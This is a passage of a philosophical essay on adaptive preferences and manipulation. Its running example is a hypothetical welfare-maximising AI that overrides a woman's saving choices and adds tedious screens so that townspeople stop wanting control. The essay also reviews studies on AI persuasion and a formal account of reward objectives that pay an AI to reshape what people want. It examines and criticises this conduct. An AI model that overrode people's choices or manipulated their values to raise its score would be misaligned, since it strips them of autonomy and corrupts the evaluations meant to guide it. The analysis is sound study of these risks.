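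Enoch proposes that a preference is nonautonomous if injustice towards the person who has it shaped it in the right way. "In the right way" covers several conditions. If a kidnapper locks Enoch in a room with a piano for years and he comes to love playing, the kidnapping caused the love but doesn't make it nonautonomous, because the injustice has nothing to do with what makes the piano attractive. Autonomy also comes in degrees on this account, so a preference is less autonomous if the injustice was more serious or did more to shape it. And a person can later make a suspect preference her own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it.

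The injustice also can't be the same damage to autonomy that it is supposed to explain, because that would be circular. So there has to be some wrong besides the AI making the woman's preference nonautonomous, such as lying to her, breaking her trust, or ignoring an earlier refusal. For the townspeople, the wrong might be that the AI abused its position by rigging the screens.

#### What follows for welfare

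Enoch is cautious about whether satisfying a nonautonomous preference makes someone's life go better. If preferences are like itches, their history doesn't matter, because an itch is a reason to scratch however you got it. A preference theorist could instead say that preferences respond to reasons, and discount those that respond badly. But that assumes standards beyond preference, and Enoch doesn't see why anyone who accepts such standards would still base welfare on preferences. So he thinks a preference theory that discounts adaptive preferences is possible but probably not well motivated. He even doubts that we have a preference-based reason to fetch the fox his grapes once the fox has stopped wanting them, though the fox might still enjoy them. Elster, as Holton presents him, thinks the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

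Discounting adaptive preferences would not help the woman much anyway. Suppose the AI makes her pleased, by 3 units, to have it set her rate, rather than just less bothered. The plan then scores 10 + 3 − 1 = 12. If the objective gives no credit for her pleasure, the score drops to 9, which is still higher than the score for respecting her choice. Blocking the plan would require a rule that keeps counting the attachment she has lost.

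Enoch thinks the clearest loss of welfare is in the value of being the author of one's own life. When the hungry woman gives away her dinner again, her choice does not add to that value the way a free choice would. He says that deciding based on wants she has only because somebody wronged her is more like being a pawn in someone else's game.

#### What follows for interference

The fact that a choice is someone's own usually gives us a reason not to interfere with it, apart from the risk of making things worse. Enoch concludes that this reason weakens or disappears when injustice has shaped the preference behind the choice, a conclusion he calls dangerous. He adds that this isn't itself a reason to interfere. Interference may still do harm, it is hard to know how someone came to have her preferences, and having the last word (what he calls sovereignty) matters even when the preference is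 not one's own.

In the basic version of the running example, the AI cannot exploit Enoch's criterion by spoiling a preference and then ignoring it, because the preference it spoils is not the one it overrides. It overrides the woman's choice of a low saving rate, which comes from a taste for spending that nobody has tampered with. The preference it has spoiled is her willingness to let it decide. If reshaping her was unjust, that willingness gives the AI no excuse, and her choice keeps all of its usual protection. The criterion protects her less in the version where the AI changes her taste so that she picks the higher rate. Her own choice then loses its protection, and a relative who secretly put the rate back could say that he was overruling the AI's preference rather than hers.

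Consent works in the same way. If someone lied to the music lover about her prospects as a composer, her permission to take away her instruments may lack its normal force, and Enoch thinks this holds even if the person who takes them didn't lie to her. Consent also depends on the alternatives. A resident who delegates to avoid filling in forty screens has agreed to delegate rather than fill them in, but not to a system that offers only those two choices.

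### Two objections from Pettigrew

Pettigrew's first objection is that preferences can come from oppression and still be autonomous. He imagines a gay man in a violently homophobic society who has always valued doing things by himself. The man can't end the street attacks or police intimidation alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over the years he comes to love working with them, until he would choose to overturn the homophobia with them even if he could do it alone. The oppression directly produced this adaptive preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to call the choices that follow from it nonautonomous.

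Pettigrew also imagines a society that thinks men are innately wise and so never corrects them, even as children. It gives girls plenty of freedom but criticises them when they are selfish or cruel. The men grow up with bad values and the women with good ones. The society is unjust to its women, since it treats them as lacking a moral sense it thinks men have, and they have adapted to the limits it placed on them. But it would be odd to say that only the men's preferences are really their own.

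Enoch could answer that the activist has made his preference his own. That is plausible, but it relies heavily on a process that Enoch admits he has not fully described. The same answer is harder to give for the women, who may never have examined their upbringing.

The second objection is that the criterion may be circular. To apply it, we need to know whether a system is unjust. Pettigrew suggests that a system is unjust partly because it doesn't satisfy the preferences of the people who live under it, or satisfies only those that are adaptive in the bad way. But a system could exert exactly the pressures needed to produce the preferences it goes on to satisfy. Everyone would then get what they want, so whether the system is unjust would depend partly on whether their preferences are adaptive in the bad way, which on Enoch's account depends on whether the system is unjust.

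Pettigrew illustrates this with a society where the roles open to women involve caring for others and the roles open to men reward self-interest. Women come to be moderately altruistic and men moderately self-centred. Neither set of preferences is irrational or bad, and the roles satisfy both perfectly. We would hesitate to call the society oppressive if the preferences are in order, but they are not in order if it is oppressive. Pettigrew thinks there may be no fact of the matter, even an undiscoverable one, about whether the preferences are in order or whether the society is oppressive, because the answer to each question depends on the answer to the other.

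Pettigrew doesn't mention AI, but his description almost exactly fits an AI that reshapes what people want. Such an AI works out what it will provide and gets people to want it. If we ask whether it treats them unjustly, it can point out that they have no complaints. If we reply that their contentment is suspect, we have to explain why without assuming that the AI treated them unjustly.

The most direct solution is to hold that some things are unjust whatever people want. On that view, a society that assigns roles by sex wrongs its members even if they all like their roles, and an AI that rigs people's choices wrongs them even if they end up pleased. This avoids the circularity, but it relies on rights that don't depend on satisfaction, and a welfare maximiser's objective doesn't include such rights.

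There is another way out in the woman's case because, unlike people who grow up in Pettigrew's society, she had a settled wish to run her own affairs before the AI began changing what she wanted. Enoch allows an earlier violation of autonomy to count as the injustice that discredits a later preference. If the AI wronged her by acting against that wish, we can know this without consulting her present preferences. But this argument wouldn't apply to a child born in the town ten years after the screens went up, who never wanted to choose.

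### Room to make up one's own mind

In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, a 2026 essay for the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew agrees with Enoch that unjust pressure is part of the problem, and asks why some preferences that arise under it can still support valid consent. His own answer is that it matters exactly how those preferences form.

Suppose your family punished you as a child whenever you wanted anything for yourself, and you now always put others first. If you offer me an ornament for that reason, it seems wrong for me to take it, even though you want me to have it. Your consent also seems defective if you agree to a dangerous operation because every book, film and teacher you encountered taught you that a life without productive work is worthless.

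In another example, Holt has never wanted children. Holt's society stigmatises childless people and penalises them in other ways, Holt's partner adds to the pressure, and Holt gives in and has a child. While raising the child, Holt comes to see games that once looked dull as part of a bond, and correcting the child less as a fight than as helping someone find out who they are. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to have a second child, their consent is fully effective, even though they would never have become a parent without the unjust pressure. Holt's preferences changed because Holt attended closely to what being a parent involves.

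Pettigrew explains the difference by how much room and what resources each mechanism leaves a person to exercise agency freely. Involuntary hypnosis leaves neither, and threats of punishment leave little room to decide what to prefer. A one-sided upbringing may leave room but not resources, such as access to other ways of thinking. Prolonged contact with the thing the preference is about leaves much more of both, even if someone else forced the contact.

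This is more useful than the injustice criterion for judging an AI, because we can ask how much room people had without first deciding whether the AI is unjust. It extends Pettigrew's view, since he leaves open what to say about pressure from a just society. Our verdict also differs between versions of the running example. If the AI persuades the woman to try managed savings for a year and then lets her decide, she is quite like Holt, but she is more like the patient if it never mentions a good reason for running her own affairs over months of conversation.

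A very capable AI creates a difficulty that Holt's partner doesn't. It might be able to pick, from all the honest experiences it could arrange for the woman, the one it knows will change her mind. She would then attend closely to managed savings, with every relevant book to hand, and reach the conclusion the AI had foreseen. One could say that she had as much room as Holt, since foreseeing what someone will do isn't the same as making her do it. But one could also say that she had very little, because the AI would have picked a different experience if it had foreseen that this one would leave her attached to control. Pettigrew's essay doesn't settle this, which is probably the hardest question about any AI that changes people by honest means.

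### The forty screens under each account

The table applies each account to the townspeople who no longer want to choose, and would not choose even if it took one tap.

| Account | What matters | The townspeople's new preference |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | Whether the change happened behind the person's back or through deliberate planning | Suspect in people who drifted into it, acceptable in people who decided to stop caring |
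| Sen and Nussbaum | What people are able to do and be, whatever they say about it | No evidence that they are doing well; they are worse off if control of one's money is an important capability |
| Khader | Whether the preference conflicts with basic flourishing and would probably change in better conditions | Probably acceptable for savings alone, suspect if the AI does this in every part of life |
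| Colburn | Whether the explanation works only while it stays hidden | Suspect until they learn what the screens are for and find reasons of their own |
| Bruckner | Whether they would endorse the preference on reflection | Acceptable if they would, which the AI may be able to ensure |
| Dorsey | Anything except the fact that the preference is adaptive | No verdict until someone names another fault |
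| Enoch | Whether injustice towards them shaped it in the right way | Nonautonomous if rigging the screens wronged them |
| Pettigrew | How much room and how many resources they had for making up their own minds | Worse as far as tedium drove them, better as far as they tried delegating and liked it |

Every account except Bruckner's gives some reason for suspicion or leaves room for one, but they disagree about what would remove it. Telling people why the screens exist would largely answer Colburn's concern but wouldn't satisfy Sen or Nussbaum. Replacing the screens with a single tap and seeing what people did would provide good evidence on nearly every account. The AI would also lose little by doing this, unless it expected people to start choosing again.

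### When whoever sets the limits also does the adapting

In the original fable, nobody put the grapes out of the fox's reach. Enoch imagines a version in which the fox is entitled to the grapes and could easily get them, but Aesop takes them away because he needs a story. If the fox then stops wanting them, his new preference is nonautonomous. Aesop doesn't care whether the fox minds, whereas the AI in the town set up the screens to make people stop minding, because their contentment raises its score.

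This undercuts the usual defence of adapting, which is that the better option isn't available. Nobody can give the music lover the talent she lacks, so helping her to love philosophy is a kindness. The townspeople's better option is available, because the AI could delete thirty-nine screens at any time. The case also reverses the Stoics' reason for wanting less. Epictetus taught that anyone who can give or withhold what you want is your master, so you free yourself by no longer wanting it. The townspeople have stopped wanting control, yet they are more in the AI's power than before.

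Their contentment also becomes poor evidence. When people adapt to a limit that nobody designed, some usually keep complaining, and reformers can learn from them that something is wrong. An AI that counts each complaint as a remaining loss has a reason to keep changing what the complainers want until they stop. Breakey argues that an adaptive preference can be a good reason for treating the person who has it a certain way, but a bad reason for deciding what opportunities to give others. By that reasoning, one town's happiness with its forty screens would not be a reason to install them in the next town.

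The line between designed and undesigned limits isn't always sharp. Nobody planned patriarchy as a whole, but many men have defended the parts that benefited them. Setting limits and adapting people to them isn't always wrong, either. Few of us object when parents hide the television remote until their children come to enjoy reading. But parents normally expect their control to end, and a child who loves books will be better able to disagree with them later. The AI's plan, by contrast, works only if the townspeople never come to want to choose for themselves.

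## Which ways of changing someone's values are manipulation

An AI could use several methods to make the woman mind less about being overruled, and most people would object to some more than others. It seems fair to persuade her with good arguments, but not to rewire her brain while she sleeps. The unfair methods are usually called manipulation, and people who object to them are objecting to how the AI changes her, however well things go for her afterwards.

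Suppose the AI wants her to care less about setting her own saving rate, and hasn't told her so. It could

- give her a sound argument that the matter isn't worth minding about
- tell her only true things, but leave out whatever speaks for running her own affairs
- arrange for her to try delegating at a time when it knows she will enjoy it
- make choosing tedious, as it did with the town's forty screens
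- alter her brain directly.

### Four definitions and their hard cases

Philosophers have mostly thought about the manipulation of individual choices. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a way of getting a person to do something she wasn't initially inclined to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2018) distinguishes this everyday kind from the "global" manipulation in debates about free will, where someone reprograms most of a person's mind. The AI's plan falls somewhere between them, because it changes only one attitude, but permanently.

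The simplest definition is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Subliminal advertising would do this if it worked the way people imagine. But the definition misses guilt trips and nagging, which leave their targets thinking hard about what to do. Expanding it to cover every non-rational influence would make it too broad, because it would include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview. Massimo Renzo says manipulators exploit reason by intentionally interfering with someone's efforts to respond to the reasons she has. That covers more of the right cases, but we need to know which reasons count. The woman has a reason to keep control of her money while she values running her own life, but perhaps not after she stops valuing it. In that case, the AI would have interfered with her response to a reason and also removed the reason.

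In 1996 Noggle proposed a different definition, on which manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions violate the norms that apply to them. Under these norms, a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. The definition fits pressure less well, because a parent who gives in to a nagging teenager and buys a phone may see everything correctly and just want some peace. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to count pressure as manipulative when it gets people to act against their own better judgement, on the grounds that this is also a mistake. But the parent might not be making a mistake by buying the phone.

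Defenders of this approach also disagree about whether to go by what the influencer thinks is faulty or by what really is faulty. An AI whose objective gives no value to control in itself would see nothing faulty in a woman who had stopped caring about control. If we go by the influencer's view, the AI could remove her attachment to control without manipulating her, as long as it told no lies and stirred up no feelings it thought out of place. If we go by what really is faulty, we have to decide whether people ought to care about control, which is what Enoch and his opponents were arguing about.

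Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* they apply this definition to online systems that covertly exploit people's weaknesses as decision-makers. It is close to Colburn's account of covert influence, and it fits deception and misdirection well.

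Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, collects cases of manipulation that isn't hidden. In one, a father spends a weekend telling his daughter that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, a woman approaching thirty has no plans for children. She works in online marketing, so she knows why she keeps seeing adverts for baby products, but she begins to doubt her decision anyway. Klenk also points out that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation whenever the target saw through it. Whether a car salesman was manipulating his customer would then depend on how alert the customer was.

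On Klenk's definition, you manipulate someone if you try to make her do, think or feel something by a certain method and disregard whether the method shows her any reasons she has for it. You can manipulate her even when you know she has excellent reasons, as long as you would have used the same method if it hadn't shown them to her. Klenk first called this disregard "carelessness". *Rethinking Manipulation* switched to "indifference" because the old word suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan with great care.

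This definition is so broad that it counts parents as manipulators when they distract a small child instead of explaining things. Klenk accepts this and adds that such manipulation is often permissible. A harder case is a woman who asks an AI to use whatever means work to stop her fretting about money. The AI would be indifferent to revealing reasons because she had told it to be, and it seems odd to call this manipulation.

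### The five methods compared

| | Bypassing reason | Violating norms of belief, desire or emotion | Hidden influence | Indifference to revealing reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | No | No | No, though the AI may hide its purpose | Yes, if the AI would have used anything that worked |
| True but selected information | No, since she reasons about what she hears | Yes, because her attention goes to the wrong things | Yes, unless she can easily find out what is missing | Yes, if the AI picked the facts for their effect |
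| Arranged good experiences | No, unless they work like conditioning | Only if they give her a false idea of delegating | Yes, if she doesn't know the AI arranged them | Yes, unless the AI chose them to show her what delegating is like |
| Tedious choices | No | Only if she gives in against her better judgement or decides that control is worthless | Partly, since she sees the screens but not their purpose | Yes |
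| Altering her brain | Yes | Only if not caring about control is a fault | Yes, unless she knows about it | Yes |

A sound argument is not manipulation under any of the four definitions if the person making it would drop it on finding a flaw. Presenting selected information comes closest to counting as manipulation under all four, and it does if we use Renzo's version of the first.

The definitions differ most on altering her brain, which many people would think the clearest case of manipulation among the five. On Noggle's 1996 definition it isn't manipulation if the attitude she ends up with is a reasonable one, and on the hidden-influence view it isn't if she is awake and watching. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, but only when it infringes some independent right. Operating on someone's brain without permission infringes her right over her own body, whether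 or not it counts as manipulation. It's harder to say what right is infringed by giving her selected information. A stranger on a train needn't give her both sides of a question about pensions, but a financial adviser should. Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship fits this case better, and an AI that manages someone's savings is much more like the adviser.

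Tedious choices are hard to classify because they change the woman's situation first and her mind only later. Claudia Mills uses "manipulation" only for tactics that work directly on a person's mind. Other philosophers count any pressure short of coercion as manipulation, and they would readily condemn the forty screens. Cass Sunstein calls deliberate obstacles like these "sludge".

Klenk's column contains the most yeses, partly because a welfare maximiser almost fits his definition by design. It uses whatever method scores best, whether or not that is a sound argument. The definition also applies to the AI that picks, from all the honest experiences it could arrange, the one it knows will change her mind. The test is whether it would have picked an uninformative experience that worked equally well and took fewer resources. A maximiser would, so it is manipulating her. Klenk's definition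 covers only what it is to act manipulatively, and leaves open what it is to be manipulated. The AI could therefore act manipulatively towards a woman who, this time, had simply heard a good argument and followed it, though that may sound strange.

One might doubt that software can aim at anything, though the doubt is weaker for a welfare maximiser, which chooses each action for its predicted effect on the score, including the effect of her caring less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simpler case, an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps whichever gets people to buy more. Some would say that manipulation needs no intention, and others that such a system manipulates only in a looser sense. A third view is that the designers are to blame for taking too little care over how their system would influence people.

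### Whether openness or a good aim makes it acceptable

Manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, so the AI could not avoid it just by announcing its plan. The father in Klenk's example conceals nothing. In a nastier case, which Klenk takes from Moti Gorin, a man is competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion. He openly tries to make her relapse by drinking in front of her, offering her drinks and praising drunkenness. She relapses and loses the job. Allen Wood finds it appalling that advertising can manipulate us without deceiving us.

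Openness still has some value, because people who know what someone is trying to do can take precautions, but how much this helps is uncertain. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes earlier research in which people wrote with an AI assistant biased towards one side of a debate. Their attitudes moved towards that side, and warning them made no difference. If the AI tells the woman that it means to make her care less about her savings, she is safer only if she can end the conversations. But her power to refuse is part of what the AI wants her to stop caring about.

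The father meant well, but a good aim doesn't stop an influence from being manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more sympathetic case, in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, is tempted to go back, and has a friend who manipulates her into staying away. Many of us would excuse the friend but still think it would have been better to find another way. Renzo says that even here the friend is imposing an end on Tonya, although that end is her own happiness.

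The friend's best excuse is that he is supporting a decision Tonya made herself. The AI doesn't have this excuse, because it is working against both the woman's choice of a saving rate and her wish to keep making that choice. The excuse would apply if she had resolved to stop fretting about money and was slipping back into it. In another sympathetic case, a teacher manipulates a student into taking a course that later makes her more independent. The student's short loss of autonomy leads to a longer gain, but the woman's loss is meant to last.

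Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as making people fall short of ideals in ways that are typically or probably not in their self-interest. Under this definition, a well-meaning AI that changes someone's values might not count as manipulative. However, the AI judges what is in that person's interest by its own objective, and the person's complaint is partly that the objective is wrong about this.

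### The reply that all values come from somewhere

One can answer that nobody chooses her first values. Parents, teachers and friends shape them, often deliberately and often without arguing for them. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation is a pervasive and sometimes valuable part of human life, and that courtship may even require it. Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad, since so much of it consists of putting people at ease. An AI that talks to the woman about money will influence her whatever it says, just as a doctor will influence a patient whether he mentions the survival rate or the death rate first.

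The encyclopedia replies with the example of a crowded subway car. A passenger on his way to a job interview can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. The example works well for accidental influence, but it is less convincing for parents, who influence their children on purpose and get them to share their toys long before they can follow an argument for sharing.

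Klenk's explanation is that parents can't rely on reasons with small children, who don't yet grasp them well enough. This excuse stops applying as the child grows up, and it never applied to the woman, who knows the figures and could follow any argument the AI gave her. Parents also leave a child what Pettigrew would call room and resources to make up her own mind later. So the reply shows that a ban on all non-rational influence would be absurd, but not that an AI may use whichever influence works best on an adult.

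### Manipulation as a cost

A common view is that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. Few philosophers think it is wrong whatever the consequences. If an interrogator could save a city by manipulating a terrorist into revealing where she hid a bomb, most of us would want him to.

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes, may try to account for the wrong of manipulation by giving the AI a penalty for each manipulative act. The AI would incur that penalty only once, just as it would go against a person's wish not to be changed only once, but it could then override the person's choices many times. A penalty large enough to stop the AI when one decision is at stake might therefore be too small when a lifetime of decisions is at stake.

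No penalty can capture what most people mean when they call manipulation wrong. They think it might be justified to save a city, but not to give people somewhat better pensions, however many people benefited. They also think it wrong to manipulate one person in order to stop salesmen from manipulating two others, which an AI that minimised the total penalty would do. On Renzo's account, the AI would be using the woman's capacity for choice as a means to its ends, and having fewer victims elsewhere doesn't make that all right.

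A consequentialist can go further in at least two ways. He can judge general rules by their results and have the AI follow the best rule even when breaking it would score higher, although the AI is then no longer a welfare maximiser. Or he can give the AI no credit for anything it achieves by manipulation. If the AI manipulated the woman into caring less about her attachment, the objective would still count that attachment at 15, and the plan would score −6 again. The AI would then gain nothing from the manipulation itself, however many decisions it affected.

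Refusing credit therefore does more than impose a penalty that other gains could outweigh. But the objective must then include a definition of manipulation, and a maximiser would look for the most effective form of influence that fell just outside it. It would probably find one, because the four definitions disagree so much.

### How far AI can already change people's minds

There is now a good deal of evidence that AI can change people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, in which 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the average condition shifted opinion by 9.4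 points, and the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted it by an estimated 15.9 points. Among people from the first experiment who were contacted a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point. A model's training mattered more, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. Of the eight strategies the researchers told the models to use, supplying plenty of facts worked best, and people changed their views more when a model made more checkable claims. About 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive set-up, compared with 16 per cent on average. Telling one model to invent information didn't make it significantly more persuasive, so the falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims.

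*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI beat 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, by 4.6 points. Its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were no more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false. This is very close to what Klenk means by indifference, although the researchers supplied the aim of persuading.

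At a follow-up five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Opinions are also a poor guide to what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The effects on attitudes did not correlate with the effects on behaviour.

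#### Opinions and values

People can change an opinion without changing a basic value. The woman might come to agree that the government should raise minimum pension contributions and still care very much about who sets her own. An opinion is about a particular issue, whereas a value such as independence guides a person across many situations and usually takes years to change.

Rahman and colleagues did measure values, in an experiment where 200 US adults advised people facing real dilemmas. Each participant either discussed one dilemma with a chatbot, which had instructions not to recommend anything, or read a fixed text written by AI. Afterwards, those who had used a chatbot gave more weight to personal concerns than those who had read the text, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, a small to medium effect. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which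 everyone handled without AI. The shift came mainly from values to do with personal success and status, so it is weak evidence about the wish to decide for oneself. Longer-lasting shifts seem possible, since Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, without a chatbot, whose effects on people's values were still detectable after four weeks.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found effects that lasted two weeks. On a nine-point scale, 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot instructed to push their ratings up or down. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from about 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later among the 47 people who returned. Participants found this chatbot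 no more convincing than one that talked about something else.

The sample was small, and the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The researchers say further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Despite its title, the study measured verdicts on particular cases, and someone can become more forgiving of one manager while still caring about fairness as much as before.

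#### Handing judgement to a chatbot

Outside the laboratory, some people ask AI to judge for them without being persuaded to. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to sort 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for users who delegated moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude, and for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs. Severe cases of each kind made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 per cent showed at least a moderate risk of one kind or another.

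Users who wanted moral verdicts typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and they seldom disputed the answer. Others had the chatbot write messages to partners or relatives, which they sent word for word. A few came back to say that they regretted sending them and that the words hadn't felt like their own.

In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got higher approval than average, which matters for models trained on such ratings. The ratings may only mean that many people like to defer, and Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself. Conversations with these risks also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't determine why.

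They detected no case in which a user's value judgements had actually become distorted. But they looked at each conversation separately and relied on users to express regret in it. A woman who had really lost her attachment to control would have nothing to regret, so this method would miss the change at issue in the argument about control.

#### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures a lasting change in the wish to decide for oneself. The design of *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) could come close. Its researchers, working with OpenAI, randomly assigned people to different kinds of daily conversation with AI for a month to see whether this changed their later preferences. But those preferences are about using AI, and a person can enjoy talking to a chatbot every evening without wanting it to make her decisions. Wheeler and colleagues say longitudinal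 studies are still needed to find out whether people keep the same limits on an AI's authority after it has served them well.

Such a study could borrow the method of Bartling, Fehr and Herz, who worked out how much money people would give up to stay in charge. Researchers could measure that sum, have half the participants delegate their everyday finances to an AI for a year, and measure it again some months after everyone was deciding for themselves again. A lasting fall among those who had delegated would be the first direct evidence that AI can weaken attachment to control. But that fall would result from ordinary good service, not from an AI trying to change anyone.

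## How an AI objective comes to reward changing preferences

An AI can learn to change what people want without anyone intending it. This can happen when its designers reward it for doing well by people's own standards and its actions also affect those standards. Training favours whatever raises the score, and it is sometimes easier to raise the score by changing people's standards than by meeting them.

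Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem, which Russell had listed as open, in mathematical form and compare objectives that might seem to solve it. (Russell is one of the colleagues.)

### A reward function for each state of mind

Engineers often describe an AI's task as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. The AI looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward over *H* steps, where *H* is called the horizon.

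For an AI that manages savings, the state might be the balance in each account and the actions might be transfers between accounts. The reward function stays fixed, so a given transfer gets the same reward in year one and in year forty, however much the owner of the savings has changed in between.

Carroll and colleagues let the owner change too. Their *dynamic-reward* version adds a set of cognitive states. A cognitive state, written θ, covers anything inside a person that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and an action can change θ as well as the world. The score that someone in state θ gives to what happens at step *t* is written *r*(*t*, θ), so each event has one score for every θ.

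A reward function has to score each step by somebody's judgment, even if the designer treats the person's mind as part of the world and keeps a single function, which might seem simpler. The obvious choice is the person's own judgment at that moment, but this is one of the choices that cause trouble.

Here, a person's "reward function" in a given state means whatever the best available method for learning people's evaluations would return if applied to her in that state. It will include biases and passing moods as well as settled values. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any method will ever recover a person's one true reward function, if she has one.

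### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

Their main example involves a man called Bob. At each step, an AI can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories makes him a believer or keeps him one. If the AI does nothing, he is his ordinary self at the next step. Ordinary Bob gives being shown the theories a score of −100, while Bob the believer gives it +100.

Suppose the AI's objective is to add up what Bob thinks of each step at the time. If it shows him conspiracy theories throughout, the first step scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so the total is

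−100 + 100(*H* − 1).

Doing nothing earns 10 a step, going by a second example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.

| Steps | Always influencing Bob | Always doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob raises the AI's reward from the third step on, and would still do so if doing nothing earned 0. The objective doesn't mention conspiracy theories, and whoever wrote it may have thought that counting Bob's opinion at every moment respected him.

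The woman with the savings is in much the same position. Suppose that every month the AI faces a decision like the one about her saving rate, and that overriding her gains 10 units each time. In the first month she minds as much as ever, so overriding her scores 10 − 15 = −5. Suppose also that she gets used to it, and that her attachment to control falls to 2 units for as long as the AI keeps deciding. Each later month then scores 10 − 2 = 8, and the total is

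−5 + 8(*H* − 1),

which beats respecting her choices from the second month. In this version, the AI never spends months persuading her that money is a chore. It just overrides her, and habit does the reshaping.

#### Ambiguity and influence incentives

Ordinary Bob thinks the AI should never show him conspiracy theories, even if he has become a believer, while Bob the believer thinks it always should, even if he has stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The woman's case is also ambiguous, because overriding her always scores −5 a month by her original preferences and 8 by her later ones. If each decision gained 20 units, both sets of preferences would favour overriding her, by 5 and by 18, and the ambiguity would disappear.

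Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a baseline, the course a person's cognitive states would take if the AI did nothing. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal under it makes those states depart from the baseline. If even one optimal policy keeps them on the baseline, there is no incentive in this sense.

The definition applies whatever the AI's motive. If an objective rewarded an AI for behaving as randomly as possible, and random behaviour happened to change people, that would count. Earlier definitions covered only influence that raises the AI's score. Path-specific objectives address that kind of influence by giving no credit for gains made by changing the person. The broader definition suits the woman's case, where the AI might be aiming only at her retirement and wear down her attachment by accident.

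The baseline is often hard to specify, though. A news feed has to show something, so it has no obvious way of doing nothing. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing the most upvoted stories as inaction, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. *Constructive Alignment* also measures influence against a baseline, and adds that the right one depends on a person's culture and stage of life.

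### Objections to the example

One can object that if Bob really gets 100 units from every conspiracy theory once he believes in them, then converting him makes his life go better. Carroll and colleagues reply that this rests on two assumptions, that a life's value is the sum of the value of its moments and that Bob's scores before and after conversion are on the same scale. They make the first assumption in all their objectives but try to stay neutral on the second.

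Ordinary Bob is facing years as a believer, so perhaps his −100 should grow with the horizon until it outweighs everything that follows. This would not settle the conflict, because the believer could raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep doing this indefinitely.

When a person scores outcomes on different scales in different states of mind, an AI can be rewarded for influence she doesn't want in any of them. Suppose she scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in one state, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in another. In both states she would rather the AI did nothing. But influence puts her in the second state, where both scores are higher, and inaction returns her to the first. An AI that maximizes the total of the scores she gives at each step will therefore influence her at every step except the last. Over ten steps, starting in the first state, it earns 0 + 8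 × 20 + 25 = 185, compared with 50 for doing nothing.

Diana's example has the same mathematics as Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudge while tired, scoring it −100, but once she has some energy she scores nudges at +100 and wishes the trainer would always give them. Many people who want the AI to leave Bob alone will be inclined to let it nudge Diana. If they are right about both, no formula that uses only the numbers can be correct, since the numbers are the same in both cases. Carroll and colleagues don't insist that the nudge is right, because Diana may have good reason not to want anyone bothering her.

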